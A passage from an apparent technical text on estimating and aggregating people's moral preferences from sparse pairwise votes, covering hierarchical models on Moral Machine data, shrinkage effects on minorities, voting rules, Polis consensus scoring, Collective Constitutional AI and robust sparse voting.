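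However, most of that 68% comes from the prior. The votes only about double the odds of a tie, so an analyst who began with a 10% chance would end with 19%. Many people would also doubt that a group could value two different moral cases exactly equally. For them, the tie is best read as shorthand for a difference too small for these votes to detect.

Eight more votes on A would help more than a better prior, because A and B would then have ten votes each against the reference, and the one with more wins would rank higher for any value of r.

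## Estimating one person's preferences with help from other people's votes

When a visitor judges 13 dilemmas and then leaves the website, the analyst cannot collect more votes from her, though that would usually be the best way to make up for having so little data. The analyst can instead treat other people's votes as evidence about her preferences. This makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can misrepresent people who disagree with the majority.

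### A group norm and individual weights

Kim and colleagues developed an early model of this kind for the Moral Machine. Kim and colleagues gave each visitor a separate weight on each of their 18 abstract features. They assumed that these weights come from a bell curve in 18 dimensions:

individual weights ~ Normal(group norm, Σ)

The group norm is the average weight on each feature. The covariance matrix Σ describes how members differ from the norm. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the weights, which are large for features on which members disagree. The off-diagonal entries are covariances, which show how pairs of weights vary together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a visitor's vote on a dilemma involving a pregnant woman changes the estimate of the visitor's weight on infants, even if none of the visitor's dilemmas included an infant.

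The analyst doesn't know the norm or Σ in advance, so both need priors. The votes then update the norm, Σ and the individual weights together. In an illustration with 1,287 votes from 99 Danish visitors, Kim and colleagues used a normal prior for the norm, centred on zero with the same covariance matrix Σ. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary person whose weights are all zero. If the members' weights were known, this prior would move the estimated norm 1% of the way to zero in a group of 99 and 20% of the way in a group of four.

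For Σ, Kim and colleagues used an LKJ distribution with parameter 2, which favours weak correlations, and does so more strongly as the number of features grows. With two features, 95% of the prior probability is on correlations between −0.81 and 0.81. With 18 features, the range for each pair narrows to between −0.42 and 0.42, so it takes more votes to establish that two weights are strongly correlated. The LKJ distribution covers only correlations, and they give no separate prior for the variances, although these determine how closely each person's estimate has to follow the group.

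### What other visitors' votes add

In the test mentioned earlier, which used eight votes per person for fitting and five for prediction, Kim and colleagues drew groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from a sample of 10,000 visitors. They fitted the full model and three simpler ones so that each comparison would measure the value of one assumption.

| Comparison | What the margin measures |
|---|---|
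| One set of weights on abstract features for everyone, against one set of weights on characters for everyone | Describing cases by abstract features |
| Full model, against one set of weights on abstract features for everyone | Letting people differ |
| Full model, against separate weights for each person with no link between people | Using other people's votes |

The model with unlinked people did no better in large groups than in small ones, because one person's votes didn't affect the estimates for anyone else. The full model improved steadily as the group grew, even though each person supplied only eight votes. Other visitors' votes therefore help predict a person's choices.

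The last two margins are harder to interpret than they look in the table, because only the full model estimates correlations between weights, and both margins include whatever those correlations contribute. The test also treated each random sample of visitors as one group, so it doesn't show that countries or cultures have norms of their own.

Eight votes can also miss an attribute, such as age. If a session's dilemmas come in random order, there is a 13% chance that both dilemmas about age are among the last five. The model then has to predict the person's votes on them from the group's votes and from their votes on other matters.

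Later studies of the same data took other approaches. Agrawal and colleagues fitted one set of weights to millions of votes from many people. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) cites Kim and colleagues for its description of the cases, but fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each country by maximum likelihood, with no group norm linking the countries.

### When opponents look undecided

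Suppose 80% of a group have a weight of +1 on sparing the young and 20% have a weight of −1. Each person's own votes give an unbiased estimate of their weight, with an error variance of 1. The group mean is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the variance of the true weights around it is 0.64. An analyst who knows these two numbers and assumes a single bell curve will calculate

estimate = 0.6 + s × (own estimate − 0.6), where s = 0.64 / (0.64 + 1) = 0.39

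The formula keeps 39% of the distance between a person's own estimate and the group mean, a pull towards the mean called shrinkage. Supporters end up at 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.4 = 0.76 on average, and opponents at 0.6 − 0.39 × 1.6 = −0.02. The group average is still correct at 0.6, but the typical opponent now looks undecided. In a Bradley-Terry model, a weight of −1 means a 27% chance of choosing to spare the young, while a weight of −0.02 means almost 50%.

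Shrinkage still reduces the average squared error across the whole group, from 1 to 0.39. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) traces this effect to Charles Stein, who showed that pulling many noisy estimates towards their common average reduces their expected total error. But in this example only the supporters benefit. Their error falls to 0.21, while the error for opponents rises to 1.10. The share of people whose estimate has the right sign rises from 84% to 97% among supporters but falls from 84% to 52% among opponents. Across the whole group it rises to 88%, so a test that reports only average accuracy, like the one by Kim and colleagues, would favour the model that does worse for the minority.

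The size of the error also depends on which output the analyst uses. The bell curve, with mean 0.6 and variance 0.64, puts 23% of the group below zero, close to the true 20%. Counting the people whose individual estimates are negative gives only 13%. The estimated group distribution is therefore a better way to estimate how many people are opposed than a count of shrunken individual estimates.

### A prior with two clusters

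The analyst could instead assume that the group has two clusters, with 80% of people at +1 (supporters) and 20% at −1 (opponents). The prior odds that a person is a supporter are then 4 to 1. If her own votes give an estimate of x, with an error variance of 1, the posterior odds are 4 × exp(2x). Her estimated weight is the probability that she is a supporter minus the probability that she is an opponent.

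| Prior | Supporters | Opponents | Supporters, four times the votes | Opponents, four times the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| One bell curve | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.89 | −0.55 |
| Two clusters | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.97 | −0.87 |

The table gives the average estimate in each camp. With few votes per person, the two-cluster prior helps only a little with opponents, because their votes are often too noisy to overcome odds of 4 to 1. It gives the right sign for 62% of them, compared with 52% under the bell curve. With four times as many votes, the average estimate for opponents is −0.87 under the two-cluster prior and −0.55 under the bell curve.

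Clusters cause a different error when some people are undecided. If a person's true weight is zero and she casts the larger number of votes, there is a 60% chance that the two-cluster model will put more than 90% probability on her belonging to one of the camps. Giving each cluster some internal spread would reduce this problem. *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama, 2015) treats each person as a mixture of shared types instead of assigning her to a single one, much as a topic model treats a document as a mixture of subjects.

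### The data that clusters require

The example assumes the clusters are known, but an analyst usually has to find them in the votes. In the Bradley-Terry model, supporters say yes to sparing the young 73% of the time and opponents 27%, so 64% of all answers are yes. One answer per person can't reveal the division, as with the two towns described earlier.

If each person answers two such questions, 44% of the divided group says yes to both, compared with 41% of a group in which everyone has a 64% chance of saying yes. About 400 people would be enough to detect this difference fairly reliably. But it would show only that people differ, not that they form two camps. A group whose chances of saying yes follow a single-peaked distribution, roughly Beta(3.7, 2.1), would also give 64% yeses overall and two yeses from 44% of people.

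Tian and colleagues prove that if each person answers t times with a fixed personal probability p of saying yes, the answers determine only the first t moments of the group's distribution, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. The hump and the two camps have the same first two moments, so distinguishing them takes at least three answers per person. Even then, the share who say yes all three times differs by only 0.7 percentage points, so the analyst would need a couple of thousand people or more. A single session of the Moral Machine contains two dilemmas about age, so without further assumptions the analyst can estimate how much visitors vary on age but not whether they are polarised. Ge and colleagues show that two answers per person can be enough, but their result doesn't apply here because it requires questions in many directions and weight vectors of equal length.

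The analyst can estimate the shape of the distribution from the votes instead of assuming a bell curve or clusters in advance. Tian and colleagues estimate its moments and then search for a distribution that matches them. The analyst can use the result as the prior for each person, which is called empirical Bayes. With enough people, the guaranteed bound on the distribution's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of votes per person, compared with 1/√t for simply plotting each person's share of yeses. However, the number of people needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with t.

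Stronger assumptions can replace some of this data. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume there are exactly two types of people, each following the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that unlimited votes on five or more options almost always identify both types' scores and sizes, even if the analyst doesn't know which votes came from the same person. With five options, the votes give ten percentages, one for each pair. The nine unknowns are four score differences for each type and the share of people in one type. Four options would give only six percentages for seven unknowns.

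One important exception is two equally large camps with exactly opposite scores, because every pair then splits 50–50 however strongly the camps feel. The two towns, one divided over age and the other over sex, are both examples. An exactly even split is mathematically rare, but an analyst studying a nearly even one would need an enormous number of votes. The proof also doesn't cover cases where there are three types or the Bradley-Terry curve is slightly wrong.

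Keeping track of who cast which votes makes groups of similar voters much easier to find. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes a method that records each person's wins and losses for every option, groups people with similar records and fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group. The paper shows that the fitted scores stay close to the true ones even if the method puts a few people in the wrong group. When there are more voters than options, the number of votes per person that is guaranteed to be enough grows with the square of the number of groups, apart from logarithmic factors. Finding small minorities among many groups therefore takes far more votes than separating two large groups.

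### Wiki surveys and the votes nobody cast

In many surveys, most people never see most of the options. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes a website where people compare two ideas at a time, answer as many questions as they like and add ideas of their own. New York City's government used it to ask how to make the city greener. The analysis treated 1,397 sessions as separate respondents and covered 269 ideas, giving about 376,000 combinations of person and idea. About 90% of these combinations appeared in none of the 26,604 valid votes.

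Salganik and Levy fill in the missing opinions with a hierarchical model, which assumes that people's opinions of each idea follow a bell curve with its own mean and a standard deviation of 1. For people who never saw an idea, the model draws an opinion from that idea's bell curve. It then scores each idea by the estimated chance that a random respondent prefers it to a random other idea. Changing the standard deviation to 0.5 or 2 gave essentially the same results, but this tests only the curve's width, not its shape. Salganik and Levy suspect that the assumed distribution of opinions is where their model is most likely to fail.

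They illustrate the danger with vegans who love bicycles, non-vegans who hate them, and a survey in which vegans answer more questions. Suppose 20 of 100 respondents are vegan, and 16 vegans and 16 non-vegans vote on an idea for more bike racks. Half of the voters love the idea, so the model fills in the other 68 opinions from a curve centred on indifference. The idea appears to divide people evenly, although 80% of respondents hate it.

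A covariance matrix like the one in Kim and colleagues' model could reduce this error by helping to infer, from people's votes on other ideas, who is likely to share the vegans' views. Salganik and Levy's model assumes no correlations between ideas. Salganik and Levy suggest adding information about respondents and ideas, which would help if somebody had recorded who was vegan.

The website uses a simpler score, which adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each idea's record and then takes the percentage of wins. In the two surveys that Salganik and Levy analysed, this score had a correlation of about 0.95 with the full model's scores. However, someone who votes 100 times has 100 times as much influence on the simpler score as someone who votes once.

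Good predictions about individuals don't guarantee good predictions about the group. *Simple Surveys* (2019) compares several types of sparse survey and reports that pairwise questions predicted individual comparisons very well but were consistently the worst at predicting aggregate ones. Surveys that asked for a binary choice instead of a comparison between items did roughly the opposite.

### Weighting voters to match the population

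Neither a group norm nor a cluster prior corrects for who chose to vote. Salganik and Levy say their respondents are not a random sample of any larger population. A common remedy is to weight voters so that their age, sex or education matches census figures, as Awad and colleagues did with American visitors to the Moral Machine.

Suppose 90 people under 40 and 10 people over 40 vote on a website, while the population is split evenly between the two age groups. If 72 of the younger voters (80%) and 4 of the older ones (40%) vote yes, the raw result is 76%. Giving each age group half the weight lowers it to 60%. Each older voter now counts nine times as much as a younger one, so the 100 votes are only about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones. The standard error rises from about 4 percentage points to 8.

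The older group's estimate depends on ten people, so an analyst may want to stabilize it with a prior. Adding ten phantom votes to each age group, 76% of them yes, moves the older group from 40% to 58% and leaves the younger group at about 80%. The weighted result is then 69%. This prior undoes more than half of the correction from weighting, because it assumes that older people resemble the younger visitors who outnumber them. Basing the prior on earlier surveys of older people, or collecting votes from more of them, would avoid this.

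If the ten older visitors came because they like technology, weighting also makes each of their atypical votes count nine times as much.

### Dropping people and groups with few votes

Some analysts exclude people who gave few answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses only Moral Machine respondents with between 100 and 500 answers. A session has 13 dilemmas, so these respondents took part in at least eight sessions. From another dataset, in which more than 3,000 people compared pairs of options, it keeps the 2,387 who gave at least 20 answers.

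Requiring a minimum number of answers makes each remaining person's weights more reliable without using other people's votes. But the results then describe people who enjoy answering such questions. If vegans answer more questions than other people, as in Salganik and Levy's example, the minimum makes them a larger share of the sample.

Dong and colleagues apply a similar rule to whole countries, treating each as one voter. They exclude countries with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas and countries whose fitted model predicts fewer than half of the votes it was fitted to. This leaves 137 countries, compared with 233 countries and territories in the original experiment.

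With a cutoff of 1,000 votes, a country with 999 votes has no influence, while a country with 1,000 has as much as one with a million. Yet 999 votes are enough to estimate a single percentage to within about 3 points. The accuracy requirement may also remove countries whose people disagree, since no single set of weights can predict votes in an evenly divided country much better than chance.

Shrinking a small country's estimate towards a regional average would keep it in the analysis, but the estimate might reflect its neighbours more than the country itself. Excluding small countries is more honest if the analyst wants to draw conclusions only about countries with plenty of data. An analyst who also applies those conclusions to the excluded countries is assuming that they resemble the rest, without stating that assumption as a prior.

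### Who defines the groups

Kim and colleagues allow a group to be a country, a culture or a region. This choice can change what the analyst infers about someone with few votes. Suppose a woman's own votes give an estimate of zero for her preference for sparing the young, with an error variance of 1. If the analyst places her in a group with mean 0.6 and variance 0.64, her estimate becomes 0.37. In a group with the same variance and mean −0.6, it becomes −0.37. With the same votes, the Bradley-Terry model then gives her a 59% chance of sparing the young in the first group and 41% in the second.

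Knowing someone's nationality or sex may do little to help predict their moral views. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) tests which facts about participants improve predictions of their judgments. Adding nationality to a model that already included other predictors raised the average log-likelihood by only about 0.0005, a relative increase of about 0.05% in the probability the model assigns to a typical judgment. Adding sex had a similarly small effect. Countries might differ more on other questions, but an analyst should check this before using nationality to fill in missing opinions.

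Grouping people by their votes avoids assigning them an identity they might reject. The analyst still has to choose the number of groups and the questions that separate them. A survey with no questions about animals, for example, won't reveal a group that cares about animals.

Treating groups as voters can hide minorities completely. In each of the 60 elections that Dong and colleagues simulated from Moral Machine data, at least one policy was approved by all 137 voters. Each voter is a model of a country, so unanimity among them doesn't mean everyone in those countries agrees. If every country were divided 80–20 over sparing the young, as in the example above, all 137 averages would be 0.6, but a fifth of the people in every country would be opposed.

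The term "group norm" can also suggest too much authority, because in Kim and colleagues' model the norm is an average of what members choose. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticises their approach on the ground that people's preferences are facts about them, and combining such facts may not show what is right. The model's estimate of a dissenter's preferences moves towards the norm because her own votes are few and noisy, so the shift is no reason to think her view is mistaken.

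## Combining the estimates with a voting rule

Once the analyst has estimated people's preferences, someone has to turn the estimates into decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues built a complete system for this with Moral Machine data. A car with failed brakes has a fraction of a second to choose, too little time to evaluate a million voter models, so the system does most of the combining in advance.

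### One average for 1.3 million voters

The system fits a separate set of weights to each voter using the Thurstone-Mosteller response model, which is close to Bradley-Terry. In this model, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution for each comparison, and the voter picks the option with the higher utility. The system then averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters. In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score.

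Noothigattu and colleagues fit each voter's weights by maximum likelihood, with no prior. But when a voter has given 14 answers and the model has 23 features, some set of weights will usually fit every answer. In that case no finite estimate exists, just as none exists for an option that never loses, and the size of the weights depends on where the computer stops searching.

In the average, one voter with a weight of 5 can outweigh two opponents with weights of 1. That might be reasonable if the first voter cared five times as much, but 14 consistent answers could produce a weight of 5 or 50 without being evidence of how strongly the voter feels. A prior on each voter's weights would keep them finite, and the prior's strength would then partly determine how much more influence consistent voters have than inconsistent ones.

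Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in individual models to cancel in the average. Independent random errors do tend to cancel across a million people, but the extra influence of consistent voters does not if their views differ from everyone else's. Noothigattu and colleagues also point to the hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues as a way to improve the individual estimates.

### Why every voting rule picks the same winner

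The final step would normally require choosing a voting rule, and different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Plurality counts how many voters rank each option first. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, and it also arises when an analyst fits a single model to everyone's pooled votes. Copeland's rule counts how many other options each option beats in head-to-head majority votes.

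Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their system doesn't have to choose between these rules. The theorem covers voting rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and that are monotonic, meaning roughly that moving an option up on some ballots never hurts it. If a Thurstone-Mosteller model describes the population, every such rule makes the highest-scoring option a winner, possibly tied with others. The same holds for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of three or more options.

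The proof relies on the fact that, in these models, if A has a higher score than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as probable as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A neutral, monotonic rule therefore cannot pick B and reject A, because it would have to favour B for its name or penalise A for ranking higher.

Real voters may not have this property. Suppose 40 of 100 people rank the options A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. Plurality picks A, with 40 first places. Borda picks B, with 125 points against 95 for C and 80 for A. Copeland also picks B, which beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

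Suppose each person's utility is 2 for their first choice, 1 for their second and 0 for their third. The average utilities are 0.80 for A, 1.25 for B and 0.95 for C. A Plackett-Luce model with these averages as its scores predicts different first choices.

| | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 voters | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Model with their average utilities | 27% | 42% | 31% |

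Plurality applied to the model also picks B, so all three rules now agree, because the model has replaced three blocs of voters with a population in which everyone has the same underlying scores, and rankings differ only through random error. Averaging the utilities has already settled the choice between voting rules. Noothigattu and colleagues mention that a mixture of several models might represent the voters more accurately, but their theorem would not apply to it.

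The same assumption removes another common problem. Suppose half of a group ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half ranks them y, w, x, u, v. Borda picks x. If u and v become unavailable, it picks y, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can't happen with Borda or Copeland when the population follows one of their two models. This consistency is attractive for a car that faces different options each time, but it too comes from the model, and the voters' actual preferences may lack it.

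### Tests against simulated and fitted voters

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on 20 simulated voters with known weights on 10 features. They measured how often the fitted models, before any averaging, led to the same choice among five options as the true weights. The choices matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. With 20 features, these figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. The Moral Machine has more than 20 features and supplies only about half as many comparisons per voter as the smaller of these tests.

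A second test measured how much accuracy the averaging loses. When the true weights of many simulated voters were used, the average model picked the same winner as a Borda count over all the individual models 93.9% of the time. On the Moral Machine data, the two methods agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

The last two figures support only the claim that the average is a good shortcut for the fitted models. They don't measure how accurately the system predicts what people want, because both sides of the comparison use the weights fitted to the 1.3 million voters. The test would give a high score even if all those weights were badly wrong in the same way. Testing the models themselves requires comparing their predictions with votes left out of the fitting, as Kim and colleagues did.

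A related project suggests that individual models can work well with more votes. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food among hundreds of organisations. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and their models predicted roughly 90% of comparisons correctly.

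### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse what averaging does to a minority with different values. In their model, everyone in the majority has one weight vector and everyone in the minority has another. All vectors have the same length, and the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart therefore disagree about half of all pairs of options, and groups with opposite vectors disagree about every pair. The minority wins this share of the disputes:

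minority's share = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority)

Suppose 80% of the population has a vector pointing east and the other 20% has one pointing north. The average has an eastward component of 0.8 and a northward component of 0.2, so it points 14 degrees north of east. The minority wins 14/90, or 16%, of the disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Share won by a 20% minority | Share won by a 40% minority |
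|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 12% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% | 26% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups' vectors move further apart. When the vectors are opposite, the minority shortens the average vector but doesn't change its direction, which is all that determines the car's choices.

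Whether this is unfair depends on what averaging is compared with. A separate majority vote on every pair would give the minority nothing, because every dispute in this model is between the whole minority and the whole majority. Averaging treats the minority better than that, but worse than a proportional division would.

The result also depends on assuming that all vectors have the same length. If the minority's vector in the example were three times as long, the minority would win 41% of the disputes. Shrinking individual estimates towards the group norm, by contrast, can leave the average unchanged, but minority members would lose votes under a rule that uses their individual models.

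### When voters misreport their preferences

People who know how the system combines their answers can exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues let each group report any vector of length 1. They prove that the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly in the majority's true direction, whatever the minority reports.

In the example, the minority's vector adds 0.2 to the northward part of the average. The majority can cancel this by reporting a vector that points 14.5 degrees south of east, because 80% of that vector's southward part is also 0.2. The average then points due east, and the majority wins every dispute. This is an equilibrium because neither group can gain by changing its report alone.

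Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium where each group settles on one report. Such an equilibrium may not exist if the groups are close to opposite. This happens with a 20% minority when the groups are at least 165.5 degrees apart, and with a 40% minority at about 138 degrees. The minority can then pull the average to either side of the majority's direction, so whenever the majority corrects for one side, the minority gains by switching to the other.

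Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate if they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to work this out, because their answers would not affect how any car behaved. The incentive would be much stronger in a vote that determined how cars behave. Misreporting would be harder than in the model, because people answer a few questions rather than report a vector.

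Two alternatives remove the incentive to exaggerate in this model. The first is to take the median of each weight, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. The second is to choose one person at random and use that person's weights, which gives the minority an expected share equal to its size. With a single draw, however, that person's weights decide everything, and economists have criticised this for leaving too much to chance.

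### Sharing decisions over time

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, propose a less random way to give minorities a proportional share. They consider a series of decisions in which voters approve one or more options each time. If 51% of voters always agree, picking the most approved option gives them every decision. They look for rules under which a group that always agrees approves of a share of the decisions at least roughly equal to its share of the voters.

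Sequential Phragmén is a voting rule that gives all voters imaginary money at the same rate. Each decision has a fixed price, and an option wins when its supporters have enough money to pay that price. They then spend that money, while other voters keep theirs. If 80 voters always want one thing and 20 always want another, the 80 together receive money four times as fast, so they win four decisions out of five and the 20 win the fifth.

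This rule makes each decision without knowing what comes next. Proportional Approval Voting instead considers all the decisions together. It counts a voter's first approved decision as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and chooses the outcomes that maximise the total across voters. With ten decisions and the same two groups, an eighth decision for the majority adds 80/8 = 10 and a second for the minority adds 20/2 = 10, but a ninth for the majority adds only 8.9. The majority therefore gets eight decisions and the minority two.

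To test the rules on Moral Machine data, Chandak and colleagues fitted a model to each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses and used these models as voters. They also fitted a combined model to 100 responses from each country. In each of 100 rounds, every country's model approved the option it ranked highest out of 100. The combined model made the same choice as ordinary approval voting in 84% of rounds. Five rules designed to be proportional, including the two above, spread satisfaction much more equally across countries and did better for those with low satisfaction.

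The combined model therefore didn't represent countries in proportion, even though each contributed the same number of responses. However, Chandak and colleagues chose options that produced high disagreement, because countries usually have similar preferences about randomly chosen options. Each voter was also a model of a country, so a minority within each country could still lose every time. Chandak and colleagues don't think this small experiment justifies automating moral decisions.

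They also applied the rules to real election ballots from Shasta County, California, and 14 Colorado counties. Proportional Approval Voting distributed satisfaction more equally than choosing the most popular option in each contest, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

Proportional rules make most sense if votes are evidence of opinion and the decisions can be shared out, as with a department's hiring. If votes are evidence of a correct answer, following the minority in every fifth case means deliberately choosing the answer that the votes make less likely. With self-driving cars, a proportional rule could also decide two identical accidents differently because the minority had saved enough imaginary money by the second. Some people might accept this as fairer than a rule under which the old die every time, but voters who judged one dilemma at a time never had a chance to say so.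 Chandak and colleagues also note that no proportional rule for this setting can guarantee that voters always do best by reporting their views honestly.

### Choice probabilities are not social values

Some systems treat the fitted numbers as values and add them up. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align With Human Values*, did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. Freedman and colleagues collected comparisons of eight simplified patient profiles from 289 online workers, fitted Bradley-Terry weights to the profiles, and broke ties in favour of the set of patients with the highest total weight.

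Noothigattu and colleagues object that these weights describe choice probabilities, not the benefit to society of treating a patient. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's Bradley-Terry strength is nine times as high, but treating the young patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much.

The mistake can change a decision. Suppose profiles P, Q and R have strengths of 9, 4 and 1, so that people choose P over R 90% of the time, Q over R 80% and P over Q 69%. The exchange can treat either one patient with profile P and one with R, or two patients with Q. Adding strengths gives 10 for P and R and 8 for the two Qs, so the exchange would treat P and R. Adding scores, which are the logarithms of the strengths, gives 2.2 for P and R and 2.8 for the two Qs, so it would treat the two Qs. Both calculations use the same model and the same votes, and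 nothing in the votes justifies treating either total as the social value of the transplants.

A high choice probability may also mean only that people agree about a small difference, as with the two drinkers in the survey by McElfresh and colleagues. If 95% of forced votes favoured the lighter drinker, that patient's strength would be 19 times the other's.

In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that the exact weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked the profiles, though using any priorities at all significantly changed who received a kidney. They report in a poster on the study that the greatest effect was on "underdemanded" pairs, which tend to need a kind of kidney in short supply and offer one that is not. So the objection was correct but had little practical effect in this case. The weights only broke ties between sets with equally many transplants. If an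 algorithm used them to decide whether one P is worth more than five Rs, the answer would depend entirely on their size.

### Agreement across groups in Polis

Public consultations often ask people to agree or disagree with statements instead of choosing between options. Polis, an open-source website for such consultations, lets participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those of others. It groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe the method in *Polis: Scaling Deliberation by Mapping High Dimensional Opinion Spaces* (2021).

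To measure this support, which it calls group-aware consensus, Polis first estimates the level of agreement within each group:

estimated agreement = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The voting rule then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in another scores 0.27, while one with 55% support in both scores 0.30. Each group has the same influence on the product whatever its size, so a large group can't outvote a small one.

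The two phantom votes come from a Beta(1, 1) prior, which gives a group that hasn't voted an estimate of 50%. This estimate can favour statements that some people have never seen.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90 of 100 agree | no votes | 0.89 × 0.50 = 0.45 |
| Statement Y | 65 of 100 agree | 13 of 20 agree | 0.65 × 0.64 = 0.41 |

Statement X ranks above statement Y as a point of consensus between the groups, although nobody in the second group has voted on X and Y has majority support in both. This order depends on the prior. If the two phantom votes were 45% in favour instead of 50%, X would score 0.40 and fall below Y, which would still score 0.41.

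There is some reason to expect less than 50% in this case. The groups exist because their members vote differently, so strong support in one may be a sign of opposition in the other. In a consultation where most statements are popular with everyone, the better prior for an empty group would be well above 50%. Earlier votes on other statements could show which situation applies.

Reporting the probability that a majority of each group agrees would help more than adjusting the prior. With the original Beta(1, 1) prior, this probability is about 50% for X and 90% for Y. Ranking by it puts Y well ahead because it accounts for the uncertainty about the second group's view of X. Requiring a minimum number of votes from each group would also solve the problem, but statements submitted late in a consultation might never reach that minimum.

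### Writing principles for a language model

In 2023, Anthropic (which develops the Claude language models) and the Collective Intelligence Project (a research organisation) used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Participants in the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each.

Polis found two opinion groups, but they agreed on most statements. The researchers selected statements with support across both groups, combined similar ones and reworded the results as principles for judging a model's responses. They then trained a language model with this "constitution". Anthropic estimated that this constitution overlapped by about half with the one its own staff had written.

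The votes averaged about 34 per statement across all 1,127 statements, or 17 from each group if the two groups were equally large. With 17 votes, the phantom votes lower an observed agreement of 90% to about 86%. Moderators removed some statements, so the others received more votes and the prior mattered less for them. Because there were only two groups and they mostly agreed, the constitution may have depended more on the researchers' other choices, such as where to set the cut-off for support and how to merge statements that people had voted on separately.

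Selecting for consensus is a sensible way to find principles that most people will accept, but it also leaves out the most divisive statements. When users raise a divisive subject, a model's behaviour then depends on its other training or on how it applies general principles such as fairness, which the two groups may interpret differently.

### Limiting one voter's influence

An open consultation may attract people who register many accounts. Binary votes limit how much each account can affect a statement's result, because each account can vote only once on the statement and all votes count equally. Numerical scores have no such limit, whether people report them or an analyst fits them to votes. If the scores are averaged, one person can move the result as far as they like by giving an extreme score. A median prevents this when many people have scored an option, but if only one person has,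 the median is that person's score.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose a regularized median for options that few people have scored. It is the value z that minimises

z² / (2L) + the sum of |z − score| over all voters

The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part acts as a normal prior with mean 0 and variance L, so it pulls the result towards zero, and more strongly when L is smaller.

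With L = 1, one voter who reports a score of 10 moves the result from 0 to 1. Raising z by a small step brings it closer to that voter's score by the same step but increases the penalty by z times the step, so the two effects balance at z = 1. A report of 1,000 would have the same effect. Each further voter who reports 10 moves the result by another point until it reaches 10. Allouah and colleagues prove that removing one voter never changes the result by more than L, whatever the others report.

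| Voters who all report 10 | Median | Average with one phantom score of 0 | Regularized median, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |

When voters agree, the regularized median is much more cautious than an average with a phantom score if there are only a few voters, but with ten or more the penalty has no effect. When voters disagree, the regularized median depends on the margin in votes, as the jury formula does. If 12 of 20 people report 10 and the rest report 0, the margin is 4 votes and the result is 4. A 52–48 split among 100 people has the same margin and also gives 4. The ordinary median is 10 in both cases.

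The method treats five fake accounts and five sincere people the same way. Suppose a proposal affects only people with a rare disease, and the only five people who score it all give it 10. With L = 1, its result is 5, so it ranks below a proposal that 100 people have scored at 6. If L is above 1.2, the order reverses. Whoever sets L therefore decides which proposal ranks first, just as the number of phantom votes determined whether an option with 2 wins out of 2 ranked above one with 9 out of 10.

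An organiser who fears 50 fake accounts and will tolerate a shift of 5 points has to set L at 0.1. That also limits 50 sincere voters to a shift of 5 points, and the five patients to half a point. Allouah and colleagues describe this trade-off for their full method, which also adjusts for differences in how people use the scale. The number of voters per option that guarantees the method will recover a unanimous view is inversely proportional to L. For four options with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, that number is 1,280 when L = 0.1, though fewer may be enough in practice.

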